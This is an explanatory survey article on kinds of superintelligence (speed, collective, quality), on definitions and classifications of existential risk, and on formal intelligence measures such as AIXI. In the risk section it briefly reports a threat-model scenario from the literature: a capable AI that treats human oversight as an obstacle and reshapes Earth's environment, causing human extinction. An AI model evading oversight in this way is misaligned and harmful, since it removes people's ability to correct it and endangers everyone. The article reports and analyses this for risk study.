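# Forms of Superintelligence, and Human-Caused and Natural Existential Risks Compared

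## What superintelligence and existential risk mean

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is the chance of such an event. Writers on humanity's long-term survival sort possible superintelligences by whether their advantage over people would come from speed, from numbers and organisation, or from quality of thought. They sort threats to humanity into natural hazards, such as an asteroid impact, and human-caused ones, such as nuclear war. The two subjects overlap because a superintelligence would be a human product, and several well-known assessments rank it high among human-caused dangers.

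### Superintelligence and AGI

*Superintelligence*, a short essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), uses the word for a mind of general ability that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in all the kinds of thinking that matter. These include creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. A chess program that can beat every human player is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. A machine that matched an average office worker at everything would also fall well short, because the standard is the best human brains.

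That machine would be closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom treated human-level AGI as the stage before superintelligence and thought that getting from AGI to superintelligence would probably take much less time than reaching AGI. In one scenario he sketched, an AI that is easy to modify designs a smarter version of itself, the new version does the same, and each round takes less time than the one before, so the whole process might take weeks or even hours.

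Some researchers don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) describes the most discussed AI scenario as a loss of control over an AGI with superhuman cognitive and planning ability. Such a system would usually count as a superintelligence.

### Extinction, collapse and lost potential

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe would be the extinction of the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) argues that this definition needs revising. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only premature extinction can count. *Homo sapiens* might also disappear harmlessly by evolving into something else. And people settled on other planets could survive after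 Earth became uninhabitable. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Even that leaves out outcomes that worry researchers just as much. In one of Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world and most future people live badly under it. Climate change could also permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support without making extinction more likely.

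Most definitions of existential risk include the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He divides the outcomes into extinction, a collapse of civilisation that cannot be reversed, and a dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value.

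Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, divided existential risks more finely by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity could die out before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it because of a collapse without recovery, a plateau, or an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding. It could also reach maturity in a form that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reach it in good condition and later ruin its prospects. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why the survivors would not rebuild. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had offered one explanation, that a fallen civilisation might lack the easily mined coal, oil and minerals that its predecessor used up. Surviving technical records would make rebuilding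 easier.

The looser category of global catastrophe covers any event that seriously harms civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the term has no single precise definition. One proposal sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 17.4 million to 100 million people, meets only the lower threshold.

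| Outcome | Global catastrophe? | Existential catastrophe? | Extinction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic on the scale of 1918 | Depends on the threshold | No | No |
| A nuclear war that kills billions, then recovery | Yes | No | No |
| The same war, and civilisation never returns | Yes | Yes | No |
| A permanent worldwide tyranny | Yes | Yes | No |
| An asteroid impact that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

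The line between the second and third rows can look callous. In 2002 Bostrom gave a nuclear war between India and Pakistan as an example of a disaster that would not be existential. According to a 2022 estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, such a war could kill more than 2 billion people, though another modelling team expects much less soot and milder effects. Bostrom takes the reason for drawing the line there from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because only the death of everyone would also prevent all later history.

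Bostrom estimated the size of that history by supposing that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each, without counting any on other planets. This total matters morally only if it is a loss when possible people are never born. Greaves observes that counting this as a loss follows naturally from a view that adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but much less clearly from theories concerned with the effects on particular people. Someone who rejects the additive view may still regard a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe while doubting that a painless extinction would be one.

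If a catastrophe is existential only when its effects turn out to be permanent, people living just after a global takeover could not tell whether one had happened, because they could not know whether the regime would last ten years or forever. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. On that definition, a takeover that will very probably last forever counts as an existential catastrophe when it happens.

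Whether hazards are ranked by extinction or by existential catastrophe matters more for AI than for asteroids. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, because being replaced by descendants who had changed their own biology might be no loss. An AI that killed every person and carried on would arguably be intelligent life from Earth too, so his definition, read literally, would not count that as extinction. The event would still be an existential catastrophe because it would destroy the potential for a desirable future. Greaves's wording requires sentience, so it would count the event as extinction if the AI felt nothing. This ambiguity doesn't arise for an asteroid that killed everyone, so the two rankings may order hazards differently.

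### Probability per year and per century

In this literature, probability usually means how confident a reasonable person should be, given the available evidence. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether a lion lives there. By the same reasoning, he calls the first atomic bomb test the first man-made existential risk. Some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but nobody could justifiably have been certain of that beforehand.

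A probability also needs a stated period, since some authors give the chance per year and others per century. If the yearly chance of disaster is *p* and stays the same, the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − *p* for one year and (1 − *p*)^100 for a century. The chance of disaster within the century is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. The Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year for its modelling. Since 0.999^100 is about 0.905, the risk per century is 9.5%, the figure given in *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a forum post that collects such estimates. Multiplying the yearly risk by a hundred gives 10%, which is slightly too high because humanity can go extinct only once. For much smaller risks, multiplication is accurate enough.

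The formula works for a hazard like asteroids, which arrive at a roughly steady rate, but it works poorly for a new technology because the danger may be concentrated in the few years when people first build it.

### Natural and human-caused risks

Existential risks are usually divided by the origin of the hazard. EA Forum's *Anthropogenic existential risk* describes human-caused, or anthropogenic, risks as arising from "intentional or accidental human activity rather than underlying natural processes".

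Asteroids and supervolcanoes are the standard examples of natural existential risks. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, the most likely cause of the dinosaurs' extinction, was about ten kilometres across. Researchers once thought the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago had nearly wiped out humanity, but ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes this unlikely.

Among human-caused risks, nuclear war endangers people far from the explosions because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Engineered pathogens are viruses or bacteria that people have made more dangerous, deliberately or accidentally. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice instead produced a mousepox that killed every infected mouse, and half of the vaccinated ones. That virus does not affect people, but it shows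 that research with a harmless aim can produce a lethal organism. Misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with human goals. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario in which a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle and alters Earth's environment on a large scale, causing human extinction as a side effect.

Ordinary pandemics are hard to classify as either natural or human-caused, because the germ comes from nature but crowded cities and air travel spread it. ÓhÉigeartaigh groups them with the human-linked threats for that reason. Ord does much the same, and explained why in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries, which suggests that they rarely kill off a species like ours, but only if the danger has not grown in that time. The danger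 from pandemics may have grown, so Ord leaves them out of the natural category. He called this a convenient place to draw the line, because the survival record applies to everything left on the natural side. But this also means that his natural category contains only hazards for which reassuring evidence exists, so part of the contrast between natural and human-caused risks comes from how he defined the categories.

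Some researchers object to sorting existential risks by origin, because the harm also depends on how exposed and fragile societies are when a hazard strikes.

### How the division developed

In *The End of the World*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) gave an early, broad survey of possible causes of extinction. Times Higher Education's review of the book, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), reproduces his list. It separates well-recognised dangers, including nuclear war, pollution and disease, from risks that Leslie thought people often overlooked. The headings "natural disasters" and "manmade disasters" apply only to the overlooked risks, and annihilation by extraterrestrials is oddly listed as manmade.

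In 2002 Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk and claimed that human activity produces the leading dangers in every category he examined. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees described "terror and error", the harm that a few malicious or careless people could do with new technology, and treated asteroid impacts as a natural baseline. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom sorted outcomes more finely and argued more fully for making prevention a global priority. Ord then estimated the main risks one by one on a common scale. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that human-caused risk first rose above the natural background with the atomic bomb.

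The numbers in these books are easy to misread because they cover different outcomes and periods. Leslie put the chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries at perhaps 70%. Rees wrote that the odds were no better than even that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive the century. The diplomat Crispin Tickell quotes that sentence in his sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003). The publisher's description changed Rees's claim to a 50/50 chance that humanity would survive, but his wording also covers a collapse of civilisation that billions of people live through.

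### Why the two classifications meet

Bostrom describes the new technological dangers as "threats we have no track record of surviving". Superintelligence is a clear example because people have lived through eruptions and ice ages but have never shared the planet with a mind far more capable than their own. In his talk with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord cautioned that a missing record does not show that human-caused risks are high. It only means that our record of survival, which lowers risk estimates for asteroids, cannot lower them for AI, and that the case for a high risk has to come from other arguments.

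Superintelligence and existential risk also share a history. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, trace modern existential risk research to a group of transhumanists, people who favour using technology to transcend human limits. Around 2000, the group came to fear that uncontrolled progress in AI threatened both their hopes and human survival. Beard and Hobson think the field still focuses, arguably out of proportion, on technologies its members also want to develop, including AI. This history is a reason to check the risk rankings carefully, though it does not make them wrong.

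Superintelligence also differs from the other hazards on the list because it might protect people. In 2002 Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, giving the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator. In the same paper he recommended developing superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against other dangerous technologies, above all self-replicating nanotechnology, which he ranked as the most likely cause of sudden extinction. By 2009 he was calling it an open question whether the consequences of superintelligence would be good or bad, and he thought the answer might depend on the goals people first build into the system.

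## How speed, numbers and quality could each make a mind superintelligent

A system could outperform people by thinking faster, combining many minds or thinking better. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a form of superintelligence for each. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many general domains far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

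In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person, but he didn't distinguish between ways of surpassing them. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, separated speed from quality. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that simply runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than added speed. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. Vinge also thought that large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users as a superhuman entity, though he didn't give this possibility its own category.

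The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described two runaway processes. In an intelligence explosion, machines design smarter machines. In a speed explosion, they design faster processors. A footnote mentions a third process, a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, which the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had discussed in 1985 along with the speed explosion. Suppose that each doubling of speed in a speed explosion takes the designers two years of their own time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the endless series totals four years. The laws of physics would stop the process long before speed became infinite. The designers need not become any cleverer during this process, so Chalmers did not count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. Bostrom's definition does count it, provided the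 difference in speed is large enough.

### Speed

Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain in enough detail to behave as the original would. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could do more than five years of work in a five-hour afternoon, enough to write a PhD thesis. At a million times the speed, it could do roughly a thousand years of work in one working day.

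The outside world would seem to move in slow motion to a very fast mind, so it would probably prefer digital work and the company of other fast minds. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light travels about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind sped up a millionfold, a signal's trip around the world would seem about as long as a long flight does to a person. Fast minds that needed to talk often might have to run on computers in the same building.

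A human-like mind running at high speed might not cope with all the time it would experience. Bostrom mentions in his notes that an emulation could go mad or fall into a rut, and that once its memory was full it would have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. An AI with a different design might avoid these problems.

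One argument for very large speedups compares the hardware of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, apart from a few unusual cells, while a processor of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times the rate. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times as fast. Signal speed also limits the size of a brain. If a signal has to cross the brain and return within ten milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across. A machine with signals at 70% of the speed of light could be about 1,000 kilometres across, the size of a dwarf planet, and still meet that limit.

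A computer with components ten million times faster than the brain's would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, point out that the brain has no central clock, that it works far more in parallel than a processor does, and that clock speed doesn't fully determine even a processor's performance. They cite an estimate by Bostrom that the brain carries out at most 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a single 2 GHz processor performing one operation per cycle would need 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, to match one second of the brain's work. The estimate is an upper limit, and no one would try to emulate a brain on one processor, but the calculation shows that thinking speed depends on how much computation each thought needs and how many processors can share it.

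Processor clock rates levelled off from 2004, according to a chart in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish faster sequential computation, which they call depth, from more parallel computation, which they call breadth. They expect both to give machines an advantage over brains, even if returns diminish.

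The hardware figures do support the narrower claim that much faster minds are possible. Bostrom argues that physics allows at least a millionfold speedup, because the brain's signal speed, firing rate and energy efficiency all fall short of better alternatives by a factor of a million or more. Machines have their clearest advantage in long chains of steps where each depends on the last. In under a second, a brain can perform little more than a hundred steps in sequence, while a processor can perform a billion.

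### Numbers and organisation

Collective intelligence is more familiar than a human mind running at a thousand times normal speed, because everyone has dealt with organisations. Bostrom treats firms, work teams, scientific communities and even humanity as a whole as collective intelligences. They do best on problems with parts that people can solve at the same time and check separately. For example, different engineers can design different parts of a space shuttle, and different staff can run different branches of a hamburger chain. A collective becomes more capable when it gains members, its members improve, or they organise themselves better.

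The improvement would have to be enormous to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom says that 50% more people would not be enough, nor would teaching a school day's lessons in four hours instead of six. His baseline is the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and people have since invented writing and printing, so modern humanity might come close to superintelligence by a Pleistocene standard. *Superintelligence 5* (2014) is the researcher Katja Grace's set of notes on this chapter for her online reading group. In the discussion below it, one reader found it strange that the threshold should change over time. If something special happens at a certain level of intelligence, it should happen whenever any system, including an organisation, reaches that level. Bostrom's definition can't identify such a level,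 since it only requires a great improvement on whatever exists now.

Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population, to show what numbers alone might do. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius of Einstein's rank, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He concludes that new ideas would appear there very quickly.

A commenter in Grace's group disputed this with figures from the history of science. Using four lists of significant advances, he had found that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much, which would leave total output flat. His explanation was that the scientific community can recognise and spread only so many discoveries, however many people are making them. Others replied that earlier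 scientists had taken the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, said that each experiment he published had to be much harder than the one before. The counts were unpublished, and as another commenter remarked, both explanations fit them. If the remaining problems are harder, MegaEarth's 700,000 geniuses would still make faster progress than a few would, but if attention is the limit, most of them would go unnoticed.

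Bostrom also separates collective intelligence from wisdom, which he describes as getting the important things approximately right. By his definition, a vast and efficient organisation could be a superintelligence, able to run almost any business and invent almost any technology, and still neglect existential risks and collapse.

### Quality

Quality is the hardest form to describe, because nobody has experience of minds above the human range. Bostrom therefore compares people with other animals. Some large animals, including elephants and whales, probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. Yet none of these animals has complex language or can reason abstractly to any great extent, so speed and numbers can't fully explain the human advantage. Bostrom attributes much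 of it to specific features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

The trained chimpanzees are his better evidence, because they had human teachers and still didn't acquire human abilities. He also cites small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who have highly developed human abilities without a large society around them. But such a band still inherits its language and tools from many earlier generations, as he concedes in a note and as a comment in Grace's reading group stressed.

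Someone with congenital amusia can't recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other respects. Ordinary musical ability must therefore depend on specialised brain circuits as well as general intelligence, and the same seems to be true of vision, language and social understanding. Seeing feels effortless only because a large amount of specialised circuitry handles it unconsciously. Bostrom infers that there may be talents for which no human has the circuits. A machine might have dedicated support for engineering or business strategy, and grasp a complicated design as easily as people recognise a face. He thinks people who gained a new faculty as useful as language would become superintelligent.

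This argument makes it plausible that minds can differ in kind as well as in speed, but it is much weaker evidence of how far above the human level such differences extend.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct reach, meaning what they can do themselves, and their indirect reach, meaning what they could do after building something else.

The three forms differ in which problems they could solve directly. All else being equal, a speed superintelligence would be best at tasks with a long sequence of steps, and a collective one at tasks that can be divided into parts or need many perspectives and skills. Bostrom thinks a quality superintelligence would be the most capable "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel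 equal to *In Search of Lost Time*, which one gifted novelist wrote. The problems he has in mind involve many interdependent parts, offer no partial solutions that can be checked along the way, and may require concepts too deep for people to discover or use.

One mathematical objection to this ranking comes from the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer called a Turing machine can compute anything computable. A person with unlimited paper and time could follow its instructions by hand, so no superintelligence could compute anything that a person could not. Bostrom accepts this but replies that what matters is what a mind can do with finite memory in a reasonable time. An ordinary person could learn to carry out a Turing machine's steps and still never come up with general relativity.

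Quality might still just be extreme speed. One commenter in Grace's group answered that the two improve performance in different patterns. Greater speed shortens every task smoothly, while a better method can suddenly make a particular task feasible. But another noted that the effects can look the same from outside. Suppose a program has to search a million records, and a new method cuts the number of steps from *n*² to *n* log *n*, or from a trillion to about 20 million. The gain comes from a better method, but an observer sees the program run 50,000 times faster.

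According to Bostrom, the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. He says present-day humanity has this reach too, on the assumption that people will one day build some form of superintelligence. But a superintelligence of any form could build the others much sooner than people could build the first.

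A fast mind or a large group can build a better mind only if the minds involved are already clever enough to understand the problem. Vinge's example of a dog illustrates this, because a dog's mind would not learn to redesign itself however fast it ran. Bostrom in effect assumes that human minds are clever enough. Progress in AI makes this easier to believe, but it remains an assumption that they could build a mind of vastly higher quality.

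### A project that includes an experiment

Suppose a research project takes ten years. Nine of them go on thinking, and one goes on a physical experiment whose speed nobody can change. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out the benefit of speeding up part of a job, gives the overall gain as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the time that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. Here *p* is 0.9. Thinking ten times faster gives 1/(0.1 + 0.09), a gain of about 5.3. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/0.1, which is ten. No thinking speed can exceed that. A mind running 10,000 times faster would finish nine years of thought in about eight hours and then spend a year waiting.

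*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI that helps design computer hardware. If generating candidate designs takes 20% of the time, an AI that does it 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and an infinitely fast AI would make it 1.25 times as fast. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the ten-year project.

Adding workers has the same limit as adding speed if all the workers do is think. Even if they cooperate perfectly, so that their number, *N*, replaces *s* in the formula, the gain can't pass ten. Cooperation is never perfect, though. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models people working with AI agents, cites Brooks's law, a rule about late projects under which communication overhead grows with the square of the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred form 4,950. Teams of language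 models also fell short of the Amdahl limit in tests described in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026).

Workers who can handle equipment may raise the ceiling. Twelve laboratories can finish the experiment in a month if it consists of twelve independent one-month trials, but extra laboratories don't help if it consists of watching one group of patients for a year. A thousand teams could also complete a thousand ten-year projects in a decade, although no single result would arrive sooner.

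A better idea might make the experiment unnecessary, for example by showing that old data already contain the answer or by replacing the test with a calculation. Skipping the experiment saves people thinking at normal speed one year in ten, but it removes nearly all the remaining delay for a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster.

| Change to the ten-year project | Thinking | Experiment | Overall gain |
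| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 years | 1 year | 1 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 11 months | 1 year | 5.3 |
| Thinking 10,000 times faster | 8 hours | 1 year | just under 10 |
| Twelve laboratories, normal thinking | 9 years | 1 month | 1.1 |
| Twelve laboratories, thinking 10,000 times faster | 8 hours | 1 month | about 119 |
| An idea that removes the experiment, normal thinking | 9 years | none | 1.1 |
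| The same idea, thinking 10,000 times faster | 8 hours | none | about 11,000 |

The laboratories and the idea achieve little alone but a great deal when combined with speed. This is a reason to expect the most capable systems to combine speed, numbers and quality, and to be wary of estimates that multiply one of these and assume the rest of the world stays the same.

The idea works only where existing knowledge is good enough to trust the calculation. One commenter in Grace's group argued that even a superintelligence would at first have to wait years to learn a drug's long-term effects, because nobody can yet simulate the human body well enough.

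The assumption of fixed speed may also be wrong. Small machines can move faster than large ones, and Bostrom cites the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for robot bodies seven millimetres long that move 260 times faster than normal. Such equipment might shorten some experiments, but it would not make cells divide or patients recover faster. The formula also assumes that thinking and experiments alternate. If people already do much of their thinking while an experiment runs, faster thinking saves less time.

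### Objections to the three forms

Grace doubts that collective superintelligence is a third kind. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Similarly, she suggests, a system can become more intelligent by working faster or by doing higher-quality work, and organising many minds is a way to achieve one or the other. It also seems a worse way to gain speed than making one mind faster. The work has to divide into parallel parts, the parts have to communicate, and no group can produce a single result as fast as a comparable sped-up mind. A person running ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together would be only slightly quicker than one. The obvious exception is that a group's members have different knowledge and approaches, but Grace answers that one fast mind could try different approaches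 at different times.

For pure thought, a fast mind probably has an advantage over a group. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) gives examples of inherently serial problems, where each step needs the result of the one before, so adding parallel workers can't make up for a lack of speed. The group has no comparable advantage, since a fast enough mind can do parallel tasks one after another.

The best reply is that speed and numbers have different requirements and limits. A group can be in many places and run many experiments at once, while a single fast mind with one body has to wait for each to finish. Engineers may also be able to build a million minds of ordinary speed before they can build one that runs a million times faster, because it has often been easier to add processors than to speed one up since clock rates stopped rising. Grace has a good case that numbers are not a separate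 way of being intelligent, but the category is worth keeping because they are a separate way of building something that outperforms humanity.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable, and thinks such a system could achieve speed, collective and quality superintelligence. He argues that people don't meet this standard. For example, AI programs can already estimate someone's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina, which he thinks no unaided person could learn to do. He adds that his definitions settle the debate over how quickly superintelligence would follow AGI, because they imply a "hard takeoff", a very fast transition.

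The conclusion follows from his definition, but most people mean something less demanding by AGI. Genewein and colleagues use the term for roughly median human ability and reserve superintelligence for systems that outperform large groups of experts. An AGI in their sense might be able to become superintelligent in all three ways without yet being so in any. A single copy running at human speed on scarce hardware would have only the direct reach of an office worker, although its indirect reach would equal a superintelligence's. How long it would take to become superintelligent depends on chips, money and research, not on how AGI is defined.

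Part of Yampolskiy's point still holds when the definition changes. Software is easy to copy, and more hardware can often make it faster, so a human-level program may not stay at human level for long. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are.

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, doubts that individual and collective intelligence can be cleanly separated. In his view, people became intelligent as individuals because they had to model one another to plan together, and each gain in intelligence made the group more complicated and harder to model. As Genewein and colleagues explain, he also emphasises that people can communicate very little compared with how much they can think, which forces them to form compact abstractions about the world and other minds. A machine that can exchange data at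 enormous rates may not need such abstractions and might never develop them. Faster communication could therefore weaken one of the things that make human thinking good. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem to pick up human abstractions to some extent, but leave open whether this is enough.

Lawrence's account of human origins is plausible, and it explains why hunter-gatherer bands are poor evidence for the effect of quality on its own. But two things that develop together can still vary separately later. A firm can get better results by reorganising the same staff, without any of them becoming cleverer. The separation is clearer with software, because an operator who starts a thousand copies of a program changes only the number of copies running.

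The distinction becomes unclear again once the copies share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each knows whatever any of them has learned. It is not obvious whether they are one mind or a billion, and he allows that a collective could become integrated enough to count as a quality superintelligence. Lawrence's objection is strongest if the three forms are separate kinds of mind. It is much weaker if speed, numbers and quality are dimensions on which any system can score high or low, because the billion copies can then be rated on all three without settling how many minds they are.

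## How formal definitions and laws set the threshold for superintelligence

A system can surpass people in speed, numbers or quality, but these categories don't specify how large its lead must be or which people it must beat. Researchers use three standards of comparison: the best individual at each task, a large group of experts working together, and humanity as a whole.

Suppose a machine were slightly better than the best human specialist in every field, but only one copy existed and it worked at human speed. It would outperform any individual, but an aircraft maker with thousands of ordinary engineers would still design an airliner much faster, and humanity as a whole can do far more than one aircraft maker.

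Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence uses the first yardstick, comparing a machine with the best human brains. His 2014 book also described a "strong superintelligence", whose abilities would far exceed the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity. Similarly, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that superintelligent systems could supplant "companies, nations, or our civilization as a whole".

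### Levels based on individuals

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a widely cited scale that rates AI systems by the share of people they outperform.

| Level | Standard |
| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | Ordinary software or human work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
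| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means having the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately. They put AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, at Level 5 for that one task. A superintelligence would be at Level 5 across a wide range of mental tasks.

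Nothing can outperform more than 100% of people, so the scale cannot measure how far a system surpasses the best individual. Level 5 would include both a machine that narrowly beats the world's best person at everything and one that could replace every research institute.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, objects that frameworks of this kind often ignore how fast a system improves itself. He instead scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, including planning, memory and self-revision, and combines the scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when they are uneven. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on nine abilities and 0.01 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.90 but a geometric mean of 0.63. A zero on any ability makes the total zero. But each score is capped at a reference target, such as the performance of an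 expert team, so the index can't show how far a system exceeds that target either.

### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to people at all. It adds up a system's performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

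Here π is the system, and the sum runs over all computable tasks μ. Each task has an environment, which responds to the system's actions, and a rule for giving rewards. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the task's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the task's weight in the sum.

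For example, a task with a five-bit description has a weight of 1/32, and one with a fifteen-bit description has a weight of 1/32,768. Improving by a tenth of a percentage point on the first task adds slightly more to the score than going from complete failure to perfection on the second. Complex tasks still matter as a group because there are so many of them.

Hutter's idealised agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world and assigning higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation, it updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. It then works out which plan would bring the most reward on average across the remaining possibilities, takes the first step and repeats the process. It needs no separate instruction to explore,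 because it gathers information whenever it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later.

Other agents can beat AIXI at particular tasks, but none can beat its weighted average over all of them. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, treat it as the end point of a continuum that runs through AGI and superintelligence. No computer could run AIXI or calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly. Programs can approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which did not immediately show engineers how to build a modern combustion engine.

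The score doesn't depend on how long a system takes to think. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment doesn't change until the system makes its next move, so a person and a copy of that person running a million times faster would get the same score if they made the same moves. The fast copy could score higher only by using its extra time to choose better moves. Similarly, a thousand copies would score higher than one only if their joint decisions were better. The measure therefore comes closest to Bostrom's idea of quality superintelligence, and it would leave out much of what makes a speed superintelligence powerful in the real world, where events continue while a system thinks.

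The measure also weights tasks by their simplicity rather than their importance. Limiting the sum to tasks of human interest would make it more relevant, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which theorists often ignore, but 20 extra bits would change a task's weight by a factor of about a million. Since the score measures success at obtaining whatever reward a task offers, a high score is not evidence that a system has good goals.

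The formula supports the idea that intelligence can increase well beyond the human level, but it doesn't show where people fall on the scale or where superintelligence begins.

### A threshold above large groups of experts

Genewein and colleagues require an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks. The hypothetical experts spend ten years on a single problem, with only the technology and knowledge of 2010. The ASI should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

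The 2010 date keeps the threshold from moving as better tools make people more capable. Without it, in the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. They could not do that in ten years with 2010 technology.

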